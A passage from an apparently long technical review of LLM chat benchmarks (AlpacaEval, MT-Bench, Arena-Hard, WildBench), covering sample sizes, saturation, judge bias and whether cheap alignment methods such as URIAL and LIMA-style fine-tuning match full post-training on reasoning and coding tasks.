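The number of prompts needed grows as 1/h², where h is the share that are useful, so halving h quadruples it. A set with h = 0.1 must be 64 times as large as one with h = 0.8. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would be enough if at least a quarter of them were useful. With h = 0.1, a comparison using those 805 prompts would detect the better model only about one time in five, and otherwise the models would appear equal. A set of 80 prompts, the number of questions in MT-Bench, would be enough only if nearly four-fifths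 were useful.

Allowing ties can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the judge declares a tie on every prompt that doesn't separate the models, and each tie counts as half a win, the win rate stays at 0.5 + 0.2h. The easy prompts no longer add random wins and losses, so the number needed falls to about 49/h. With h = 0.1, that is about 490 prompts instead of 4,900. About 49 of the 490 are useful, and the easy ones cost money but add almost no noise. Ties do harm when the judge also declares them on prompts where one answer is clearly better.

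In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and therefore recommends at least 1,000 for a new test. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which would lower the answer to about 730. Both question counts are far above MT-Bench's 80 questions and well above Arena-Hard's 500 prompts.

### Ceilings, floors and the choice of baseline

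AlpacaEval originally compared every model with Davinci003. On that version's leaderboard, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, while Claude had 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. The benchmark could still separate GPT-4 from the other two, but a stronger model could score at most 4.7 points higher than GPT-4.

Suppose a new model beats GPT-4 in 60% of direct comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it would beat Davinci003 about 96.8% of the time, only 1.5 points more often than GPT-4 does. On 805 prompts, that gap is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference. With GPT-4 as the baseline, the new model would score 60% on the same prompts, nearly six standard errors above the baseline's 50%.

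AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced its baseline, Davinci003, with GPT-4 Turbo and kept the instructions, which removed the ceiling without making any prompt harder. It also switched to a judge that gives a graded preference instead of a plain win or loss, so comparing the old and new leaderboards doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. The project's documentation still warns that the prompts may not represent advanced use.

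A strong baseline creates the floor effect described earlier. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one verdict gives about a model's strength is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of winning. This is greatest when p is 50%. Llama-2-7B-chat wins only 4.6% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, so each verdict gives about 18% as much information as one against an equal opponent. For that model, 500 prompts are equivalent to about 90 against an equal opponent. GPT-4's comparisons on the original AlpacaEval were almost as uninformative, because it won nearly all of them and p(1 − p) is also small when p is close to 100%.

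If an alignment method produced a model that beat Llama-2-7B-chat in 60% of direct comparisons, that model would score about 6.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 4.6% for Llama-2-7B-chat. A 10-point advantage over an even split would shrink to about 2 points. Comparing the two models directly would avoid this.

MT-Bench has no baseline, but it has a fixed maximum and a coarse scale. Rounding to whole numbers adds little noise, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points compared with the 2 points assumed above. The scale does more harm when a judge gives both good and very good answers a 9. If the judge always does this, adding prompts will not reveal the difference. A judge that reads two answers side by side can still prefer one, even if each would have received a 9 on its own.

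### Separability of the three benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the benchmarks on the same 20 models, again with Chatbot Arena's English ranking as the reference.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per model | 160 turns | about 800 | 500 |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Rank correlation | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |

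The paper's text gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6%, apparently repeating the separability figure, but its table has 26.6%.

AlpacaEval separates almost as many pairs of models as Arena-Hard, 158 compared with 166. Easy prompts can therefore separate models confidently if there are enough of them and the judge compares answers in pairs. MT-Bench separates only 43 pairs, even though a quarter of its questions involve coding or mathematics, compared with about 9% of AlpacaEval's. Difficulty can hardly explain why MT-Bench separates so many fewer pairs than AlpacaEval.

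A rough calculation suggests that more ratings would close more than half of the gap in separability between MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. If the 20 models' MT-Bench scores were evenly spread and their intervals equally wide, using 805 independent ratings instead of 160 would make the intervals less than half as wide and raise separability from 22.6% to roughly 59%. The rest of the gap might come from comparing answers in pairs or from a baseline closer in quality to the models.

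Despite its low separability, MT-Bench has nearly as high a rank correlation with human votes as AlpacaEval. Its agreement figure is about as high as 43 separated pairs could produce, so it seldom confidently puts the wrong model ahead. It is weak at distinguishing models with close scores, and claims of parity usually rest on such scores.

### Selected prompts against random ones

The three benchmarks differ in size, scoring and baseline as well as difficulty. A fairer test of difficulty changes only how the prompts are chosen and keeps the number of prompts and the judge the same. Li and colleagues did this with WildChat, the collection of real conversations that WildBench also uses. They selected 250 prompts with their usual method and 250 at random.

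A similar test in the appendix compares Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with two random samples of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge saw each pair of answers once instead of twice, with the baseline's answer first. The ten-model check described earlier, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the annotator, also included two random samples.

| Test | Prompts | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Rank correlation |
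|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 250 prompts | selected | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| | random | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 500 prompts, 20 models | selected | 80.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| | random, sample 1 | 74.7% | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| | random, sample 2 | 76.3% | 66.1% | 72.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, ten models | selected | 88.9% | 88.4% | 96.4% |
| | random, sample 1 | 68.9% | 55.8% | 73.3% |
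| | random, sample 2 | 64.4% | 58.1% | 70.9% |

In the WildChat test, selecting prompts instead of drawing them at random raised separability by 11 points and doubled the rank correlation. The separability figures correspond to 39 of 45 pairs for the selected prompts and 34 for the random ones, which implies ten models. The agreement figures imply that the less popular model ranked higher in about nine of the 34 pairs that the random prompts separated with confidence, and in none of the 39 that the selected prompts did. Selection therefore improved the ranking of the models more than it increased the number of pairs separated.

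The test with 20 models shows the same pattern. Separability was only 4 to 6 points lower for the random samples than for Arena-Hard, but their rank correlations were 22 to 30 points lower. By a rough estimate, the first random sample confidently reversed 10 to 24 pairs, and Arena-Hard at most eight. With the ten models, however, selection also raised separability by 20 to 25 points, so the benefit to separability evidently depends on which models are compared.

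A rank correlation based on ten models is imprecise, and 45.5% is compatible with a true value from about −20% to 80%. Li and colleagues also drew only one random set from WildChat. But all five random samples across the three tests ranked the models worse than the selected prompts did, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

A random sample also includes some harder prompts. About 18% of Chatbot Arena's prompts pass Arena-Hard's quality cut-off, so a random sample of 500 should contain about 90 that pass. The 20 models also range from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-70B-chat, and models that different can produce visibly different answers even to simple requests. Both factors help explain why random prompts separated three-quarters of the pairs, whereas the illustration above required thousands of prompts to separate two models that differed only on a few hard ones.

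The confident reversals are harder to explain by chance. The human ranking comes from votes on the site's ordinary prompts, which the random samples resemble more closely than Arena-Hard does. If GPT-4-Turbo judged those prompts as visitors do, the random samples should have matched the human ranking well. GPT-4-Turbo apparently agreed with people less on ordinary prompts than on hard ones, perhaps because an easy prompt leaves it little to judge except style.

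Suppose the judge in the illustration no longer picks at random on the easy prompts but is biased toward the weaker model's style, and chooses its answer 55% of the time. The better model's overall win rate becomes 0.45 + 0.25h, which is below 50% whenever h, the share of hard prompts, is less than 0.2. With h = 0.1, it is 47.5%. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would then only increase statistical confidence in the wrong ranking, while raising h above 0.2 would correct it.

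The appendix also gives some evidence on how the number of verdicts affects separability. With the same prompts and models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs when the judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and 80.5% when it compared them once. Some of this gain is probably real, because a second verdict reduces noise and balances out the judge's preference for one position. The rest may come from counting two related verdicts as if they were independent.

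### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied the same loss of separability across 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems attainable. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but still score well below that level, in which case better models may separate again.

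Their saturation index uses the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, both as proportions between 0 and 1. It divides the gap between them by an estimate of its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are bunched together relative to the noise, and close to 0 when they are well spread. Akhtar and colleagues count a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9.

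The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because its ceiling is the best observed score. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. GPT-4's scores on MT-Bench and the original AlpacaEval are clearer cases of a ceiling.

The count of 29 also depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The ordinary standard error divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large test sets won't dominate the results. This treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. On the mathematics test Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be about 0.14, which Akhtar and colleagues class as low, although a 1-point gap would still be too small to be statistically significant.

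When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same class on the five-class saturation scale. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their claim that nearly half are saturated.

The study found that a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation:

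- **Size.** Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, since a larger n reduces the estimated standard error and so lowers the index even when the scores are the same.
- **Age.** Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was a consistent predictor in a regression that included the other properties.
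- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers warn that age may still account for some of the difference.

Several common precautions against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that require free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, so the open-ended format of chat benchmarks doesn't protect them. Private test sets resisted saturation no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more resistant, mostly because they were newer.

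Arena-Hard is among the 60 benchmarks, but MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are not. The researchers designed their error estimate for tests that score accuracy, and they acknowledge that judged benchmarks need a different one. The finding about size still fits the comparison of MT-Bench with AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts but far more of them.

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to ensure that differences between models exceed the noise, either by using more or harder questions or by reporting scores for separate groups of questions. Reporting separate scores requires no new prompts, but the groups may be small. AlpacaEval, for example, has only about 72 coding and mathematics prompts. If two assistants were compared head-to-head on those prompts alone, the confidence interval would extend about 12 points on each side of an even result. Those 72 prompts are enough to detect a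 model that wins 70% of the time, but detecting one that wins 60% with the same power would take nearly 200.

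## Do cheap methods fall behind when prompts demand reasoning, coding or expert knowledge?

Cheap methods usually fall behind on questions with checkable answers, where the models they produce can trail the developer's own version by 25 percentage points. The results are less consistent when a judge compares open-ended answers. Some cheap methods fall behind even on easy prompts, and a few keep up on hard ones.

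### Models trained to imitate ChatGPT

The earliest clear evidence comes from models trained to imitate ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gathered about 87,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of this text. The dataset was far larger than LIMA's thousand examples, but it was free, and the training needed no new human feedback.

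About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. This was sensible, but it excluded some of the prompts most likely to show a difference.

On tests with known answers, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. These tests were MMLU, HumanEval (programming) and Natural Questions (factual questions about Wikipedia topics). Performance improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's answer is wrong throughout.

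This result is consistent with both the easy-prompt explanation and the judge explanation, since the chat prompts left out coding and the crowd workers evidently missed factual errors. It is weaker evidence about alignment methods, because ChatGPT and the imitation models had different base models. Gudibande and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the base models, which fits the idea that abilities come from pretraining.

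They also trained a model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Its accuracy on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's, whereas training on a large amount of general conversation had not produced such a gain. The score requires an exact match with the reference answer, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer briefly.

### The URIAL retest

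In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench to compare nine base models using URIAL with the versions tuned by the models' developers. Many of the URIAL scores came from the URIAL project's own code repository, so settings chosen to make URIAL look bad can't explain those scores.

| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned version | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned version |
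|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

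URIAL leads on the first turn with only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1. Both were in its original evaluation, and the original finding did not extend to most of the other models.

From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned version's first-turn score rose by 1.59 points, but URIAL's rose by only 0.10. That goes against the prediction that a better base model helps both. With Mistral's update, URIAL's score fell while the tuned version's rose. One possible reason is that developers had become better at post-training. Zhao and colleagues suggest another, that URIAL's examples suited the older models used to develop them.

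These results also limit how much easy prompts can explain. If first-turn ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, as assumed earlier, the 95% confidence intervals from 80 ratings stop overlapping at a difference of about 0.9 points. URIAL's 0.24-point lead with Llama-2-70B is well within the noise, but its 1.25-point deficit with Llama-3-70B is not. Even a small benchmark that separates few models, such as MT-Bench, can therefore detect large differences between methods, though it misses small ones.

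There is also a gap on AlpacaEval 2.0, although its prompts are easier. Zhao and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 8.2% for Mistral-7B v0.2 with URIAL, while the public leaderboard lists 17.1% for the tuned version.

### URIAL's gap by category

If easy prompts were hiding URIAL's weakness, the tuned version's lead should be small for writing and large for coding, mathematics and reasoning. The table shows that lead in each MT-Bench category, over both turns. A negative number means URIAL scored higher.

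| Category | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-70B | Average of nine base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.40 | 3.50 | 1.61 |
| Mathematics | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.46 |
| Reasoning | −0.15 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Extraction | −0.30 | 3.55 | 1.56 |
| Writing | 0.00 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| Roleplay | 0.57 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| Science and technology | 0.38 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Humanities | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.18 |

Averaged over all nine models, the gaps in coding, mathematics and reasoning are close to those in the other categories, and writing has the largest gap. With Llama-3-70B, the gaps in coding and mathematics are about twice as large as the gap in writing, but each category has only ten questions, so a gap for a single model is imprecise. The averages support the easy-prompt explanation much less than one would expect.

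The maximum score of 10.00 hides part of the pattern. The tuned Llama-3-70B reached it in the humanities but scored 7.85 in coding, which left room for a wider gap.

The second turn also distorts the category scores. URIAL trailed by an average of 0.84 points on the first turn and 2.04 on the second across the nine models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that URIAL handles follow-up questions badly because each of its three examples contains only one question and answer. To test this, they added three two-turn examples for Llama-3.1-8B, with follow-ups written by GPT-4o. When the prompt labelled the one-turn and two-turn examples separately, the second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, which closed more than half of the gap to the tuned version's 7.73. Much of the second-turn deficit could therefore be repaired by changing the prompt and had little to do with reasoning.

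### Decoding settings and better examples

Decoding settings determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. With URIAL's settings, the program lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, then always picks the most probable token. MT-Bench's usual settings don't penalize repeated tokens, and they add some randomness for many questions.

Zhao and colleagues found that with URIAL's decoding settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on MT-Bench's first turn. URIAL's prompt raised this only to 7.00. On this benchmark, much of the apparent effect of the three well-written examples came from the decoding settings. The examples matter more on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the same model won about 3% of comparisons without them and 8% with them.

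The tuned model scored about the same under every sampling setting the researchers tried, while the base model did badly with more random sampling. Post-training had apparently made unsuitable continuations so unlikely that even random sampling seldom picked one. A benchmark that uses one favourable setting for every model won't show this benefit.

Choosing better examples narrowed the gap further. The researchers tried 100 candidate examples and kept the one that most improved the MT-Bench score, then searched for two more. With all three added to URIAL, Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.81, within half a point of the tuned version. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 7.3% to 8.2%, so some of the gain on MT-Bench probably came from fitting the prompt to MT-Bench itself.

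Putting ten random examples from a better dataset in the prompt raised AlpacaEval win rates more, to 15.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.9% for Mistral-7B v0.2, close to the 17.1% of Mistral's tuned version. Adding more than 10 to 30 examples did not consistently improve results on either benchmark. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data kept improving Mistral beyond 50 examples and also improved second-turn answers, although all the training examples had only one turn.

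### A thousand general examples against a thousand mathematics examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy directly instead of using chat prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions. Answering a multi-hop question requires linking two facts, such as who played a character in a film and what government post that actor later held.

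Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D approximately as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the task and the model. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The law must eventually break down because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it fitted the data up to several thousand examples. LIMA's chat grades stopped improving at about 2,000 examples.

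The researchers had GPT-4o sort wrong answers by type of error to see what the model learned from the extra examples. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling. This supports only the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis that says a model learns style very quickly.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study.

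| Test | Accuracy: LIMA examples | Accuracy: task examples | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version | Judge preferred neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On at least 31.8% of the mathematics questions, only the task-trained version was right. The judge, GPT-4o, declared a tie or preferred the task-trained version on less than half that many, so it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of all questions, or more than 200 of the 1,319. GPT-4o could solve most grade-school problems, so it could probably have found the errors. It seems to have rewarded the fuller chat-style explanation over the terse format of the GSM8K solutions.

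On the multi-hop questions, the judge preferred the more accurate version, so judged preference and accuracy do not always conflict. That test had only 100 questions, and although the measured difference in accuracy was 15 points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27.

This experiment compares general examples with examples that closely resemble the test. Both versions used 1,000 examples, so it doesn't compare cheap alignment with full post-training. The 14.7% also seems to depend on how the researchers ran the test. *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park et al., 2024) reports GSM8K scores of 50.0% for the untouched Llama-3-8B base model and 51.3% after SFT on 1,000 of its own general examples. Its test prompt probably included worked examples. If so, LIMA's low score may partly mean that the model didn't use an ability it had, and the mathematics examples may mostly have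 restored its use.

### Cheap methods on WildBench and Arena-Hard

URIAL and LIMA do not appear to have published scores on WildBench or Arena-Hard. Kaur and colleagues ran the closest test, evaluating several base models on WildBench after SFT on 1,000 examples.

They had GPT-4-Turbo list the skills that users' requests call for, then write requests that each combine two randomly chosen skills, and answer them. One request asks for an American literature unit that also trains pupils' critical thinking. Making 4,000 examples cost less than $600. Automating the work avoids a problem that Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in the LIMA study, that writing careful examples takes a lot of mental effort.

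The table compares SFT on 1,000 of these examples with the developer's tuned version of the same base model. The WildBench figures are WB-Reward scores with GPT-4-Turbo as the only baseline.

| Base model | Version | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | WildBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 examples | 27.8 | −41.5 | 51.3 | 62.3 |
| | developer's | 22.9 | −46.3 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
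| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 1,000 examples | 38.3 | −30.7 | 35.1 | 59.2 |
| | developer's | 17.1 | −54.7 | 43.7 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 examples | 39.6 | −37.2 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| | developer's | 37.2 | −28.8 | 79.1 | 71.6 |

With two of the three base models, the cheap version beat the developer's version on both AlpacaEval and WildBench, so moving to harder chat prompts did not reliably end the reported parity. Gemma-2-9B was the only base model for which the ranking changed as the easy-prompt explanation predicts. On GSM8K, where a program checks the answer, all three cheap versions scored 8 to 25 points lower than the developers' versions. The differences on MMLU were small, which fits the idea that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

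The cheap versions had several advantages on WildBench. GPT-4-Turbo wrote their training answers and also judged the benchmark. When the researchers switched AlpacaEval's judge to Claude 3 Opus, models trained on an earlier version of the data did even better, which makes favouritism towards GPT-4-Turbo's style less likely. But they didn't repeat this check on WildBench or use its optional length rule, and their models wrote long answers. Most of the developers' scores came from public leaderboards, so small differences in how people ran the tests could affect the comparison.

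Mistral's score depended heavily on the teacher model. After SFT on the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca, an older dataset with answers by GPT-4, it scored −63.4 on WildBench, below the developer's version. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the answers to the same instructions, the score rose to −43.3, well above the developer's version. A model can thus learn much of an expensive model's style from a thousand examples, and perhaps some of its quality. The method is cheap partly because OpenAI had already paid to post-train the teacher.

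Kaur and colleagues caution that "our results look stronger on paper than they actually are". They note that a model can win half its comparisons with a leading one and still give unsuitable answers too often for real use.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, made a more controlled comparison by running several versions of Llama-3.1-8B through the same tests. They used 6,000 SFT examples, too many for the method to count as cheap. One version also received RLHF-style training on about 7,500 real user prompts, but it was not trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

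| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a plain template | 1.7 | −87.6 | 0.8 | 36.6 |
| SFT on 6,000 examples | 26.8 | −10.6 | 5.1 | 59.7 |
| Same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.7 | 33.2 | 16.3 | 61.2 |
| Meta's tuned version | 32.1 | −7.0 | 5.1 | 70.0 |

The 6,000-example version came close to Meta's, whose training pipeline used more than 25 million examples. The two scored the same on Arena-Hard v2, but both lost nearly every comparison there, so a floor effect could hide a real difference. On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU knowledge test, the 6,000-example version scored 10 points lower. That gap is much larger than the MMLU gaps in the study by Kaur and colleagues, so how far a model trained on few examples falls behind on knowledge may depend on how it is asked for the answer.

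Reinforcement learning raised the chat scores far above SFT alone, on both easy and hard prompts, but it raised the MMLU-Redux score by only 1.5 points. Whether a cheap method matches full post-training therefore also depends on the full method used for comparison. On these chat benchmarks, Meta's version was much easier to match than a model trained specifically to maximize a reward model's score.

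More SFT data alone was not always enough to match a large tuned model. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned the Llama-3-70B base model on 80,000 examples, which raised its Arena-Hard score but still left it below Meta's tuned version.

### Missing ability or missing alignment?

Defenders of cheap alignment can argue that the mathematics gap has little to do with alignment. A developer's tuned model may have trained on thousands of mathematics problems, while LIMA's examples were meant only to teach it to behave as an assistant. If the tuned model then solves more problems, the extra mathematics training could explain why, so the result doesn't show that it is better aligned. By this argument, a fair comparison would train both models on the same mathematics data.

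*LIMIT* (2023) fine-tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B on either LIMA's examples or a dataset of 56,200 conventional instructions. GPT-4 rated the LIMA versions higher, but they did worse on standard tests such as MMLU. Models trained on random samples of 1,000 to 5,000 conventional instructions did about as well on those tests as models trained on the full dataset, though GPT-4 rated them poorly. Combining 1,000 examples of each kind improved both results. The kind of example mattered more than the number, so fine-tuning on few examples need not lead to poor results on standard tests.

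But a gap on mathematics problems could have two causes, with different consequences for the superficial alignment hypothesis. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates eliciting abilities the model already has from creating new ones. We cannot tell which has happened from the type of training. SFT on very good answers may teach a model something new, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its base model may only amplify abilities it already had.

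LIMO and s1, two projects from 2025, each trained a model to solve competition mathematics with about a thousand worked solutions or fewer. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through full post-training, so their results show that a thousand examples can add a great deal to a finished assistant, but not whether a thousand would be enough for a base model. Small reasoning datasets are nonetheless often cited as evidence for elicitation, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count LIMO among the evidence that a few examples can adapt a pretrained model to complex tasks.

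Sampling methods provide a cleaner test, because they leave the weights unchanged. *Power sampling*, introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), draws whole answers with probabilities

p_new(answer) ∝ p(answer)^α, with α = 4.

If one answer was originally twice as likely as another under the model, it becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, whereas power sampling favours answers that are likely as a whole. A program can't list every possible answer, so it repeatedly proposes a replacement for part of the current one and keeps or rejects the change according to these probabilities.

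*Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) compares ordinary decoding with power sampling on four benchmarks. These are the results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.8% | 70.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 62.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 7.05% | 8.59% |

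The base model could evidently solve many more mathematics and programming problems than it did with ordinary sampling. On GPQA, the gain was only 4 points, or about eight more correct answers out of 198 questions. This may be because better sampling can't supply expert knowledge that the model never learned.

Mathematics scores rose by 21 points and programming scores by 29, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose by only 1.5 points, which is small enough to be noise. This is unusually direct evidence for the easy-prompt explanation, because the weights were identical and only the quality of the reasoning should have changed much. The judge explanation fits less well, since few AlpacaEval prompts benefit much from better reasoning.

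Power sampling saves on training but needs much more computation for every answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a more efficient approximation that scored 70.8% on MATH500 and 75.6% on HumanEval with what appears to be the same model. The results may also depend on the base model. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's developers tuned it more heavily towards common benchmarks than Meta tuned Llama 3.1.

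*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) examines what SFT contributes before reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a base model with a billion parameters, on GSM8K solutions into which they had inserted errors such as wrong operators, invented numbers and forgotten steps. A program carried each error through to the final answer. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and rewards the correct ones.

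| Training before the test | GSM8K accuracy, best of two attempts |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct solutions | 43.6% |
| SFT on entirely corrupted solutions | 13.8% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then GRPO | 60.7% |
| SFT on entirely corrupted solutions, then GRPO | about 60% |
| SFT on eight incorrect three-line sums, then GRPO | 69.3% |
| GRPO alone | 35.0% |

A solution in the eight-example set might include the equation 655 + 115 = 26, so the examples could teach a model how to lay out an answer but not how to do arithmetic. Training on them still made reinforcement learning far more effective than it was alone. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn form from SFT and reasoning from reinforcement learning. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly found that formatting errors disappear within about 100 examples.

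Chance differences between training runs probably affected the 69.3% result, since eight correct sums led to only 60.9% and there is no obvious reason why false arithmetic should work better. All the results come from one small model and one benchmark, and the reinforcement learning used all 7,473 of GSM8K's training problems. The experiment shows that a few examples can be enough to prepare a model for full post-training, but it gives no reason to think they can replace it.

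For grade-school and competition mathematics, much of the missing performance seems to be ability that the base model has but does not use. This supports the claim that abilities come from pretraining, but not the claim that cheap alignment is as good as full post-training, because a user who needs a calculation gets a wrong answer whether the model lacks the ability or fails to use it. To draw the ability out, a developer must add examples for each kind of task, use more computation on every answer or run the reinforcement learning that the cheap method was supposed to make unnecessary.

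Post-training can do more than draw out an ability or change a format. Raghavendra and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on questions that required combining an older fact with news from after its training data ended. With the relevant news item in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly, a version tuned on LIMA's examples 48%, and versions already trained on multi-hop reasoning 71%. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training altered weights in a model's early layers and changed how it used information from a text, which made its judgments worse.

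Training for reasoning alone does not produce a good general assistant either. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained mainly on mathematics scored on average 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than models trained to reason about ordinary requests. Ability and helpfulness are partly separate, as defenders of cheap methods would argue, and full post-training usually has to supply both.

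### The gaps side by side

In the table below, a positive number means the cheaper or more general method scored higher, and a negative number means it scored lower. MT-Bench gaps are in points out of 10, WildBench gaps are in points on a scale 200 points wide, and the others are in percentage points, so sizes are comparable only within one benchmark. For MT-Bench, the easier prompts cover writing, roleplay and humanities, and the demanding ones cover coding, mathematics and reasoning.

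| Comparison | Easier prompts | Demanding prompts | What differs besides the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT imitation v ChatGPT (Gudibande and colleagues) | about 70% of answers rated equal or better | little or none of the base model's gap closed | base models; human raters on the easier prompts, answer keys or program tests on the others |
| URIAL v tuned Llama-2-70B (Zhao and colleagues) | MT-Bench −0.2 | MT-Bench 0.0 | training data; same base model and judge |
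| URIAL v tuned Llama-3-70B (Zhao and colleagues) | MT-Bench −1.9 | MT-Bench −2.8 | training data; same base model and judge |
| LIMA examples v mathematics examples (Raghavendra and colleagues) | not tested | GSM8K −31.8, though the judge preferred the LIMA version on 84.4% | training data; same base model and number of examples |
| 1,000 examples v tuned Llama-3-8B (Kaur and colleagues) | AlpacaEval +4.9 | WildBench +4.8; GSM8K −24.9 | training data; tuned version's chat scores from leaderboards; no judge on GSM8K |
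| 1,000 examples v tuned Mistral-7B v0.2 (Kaur and colleagues) | AlpacaEval +21.2 | WildBench +24.1; GSM8K −8.6 | as for Llama-3-8B |
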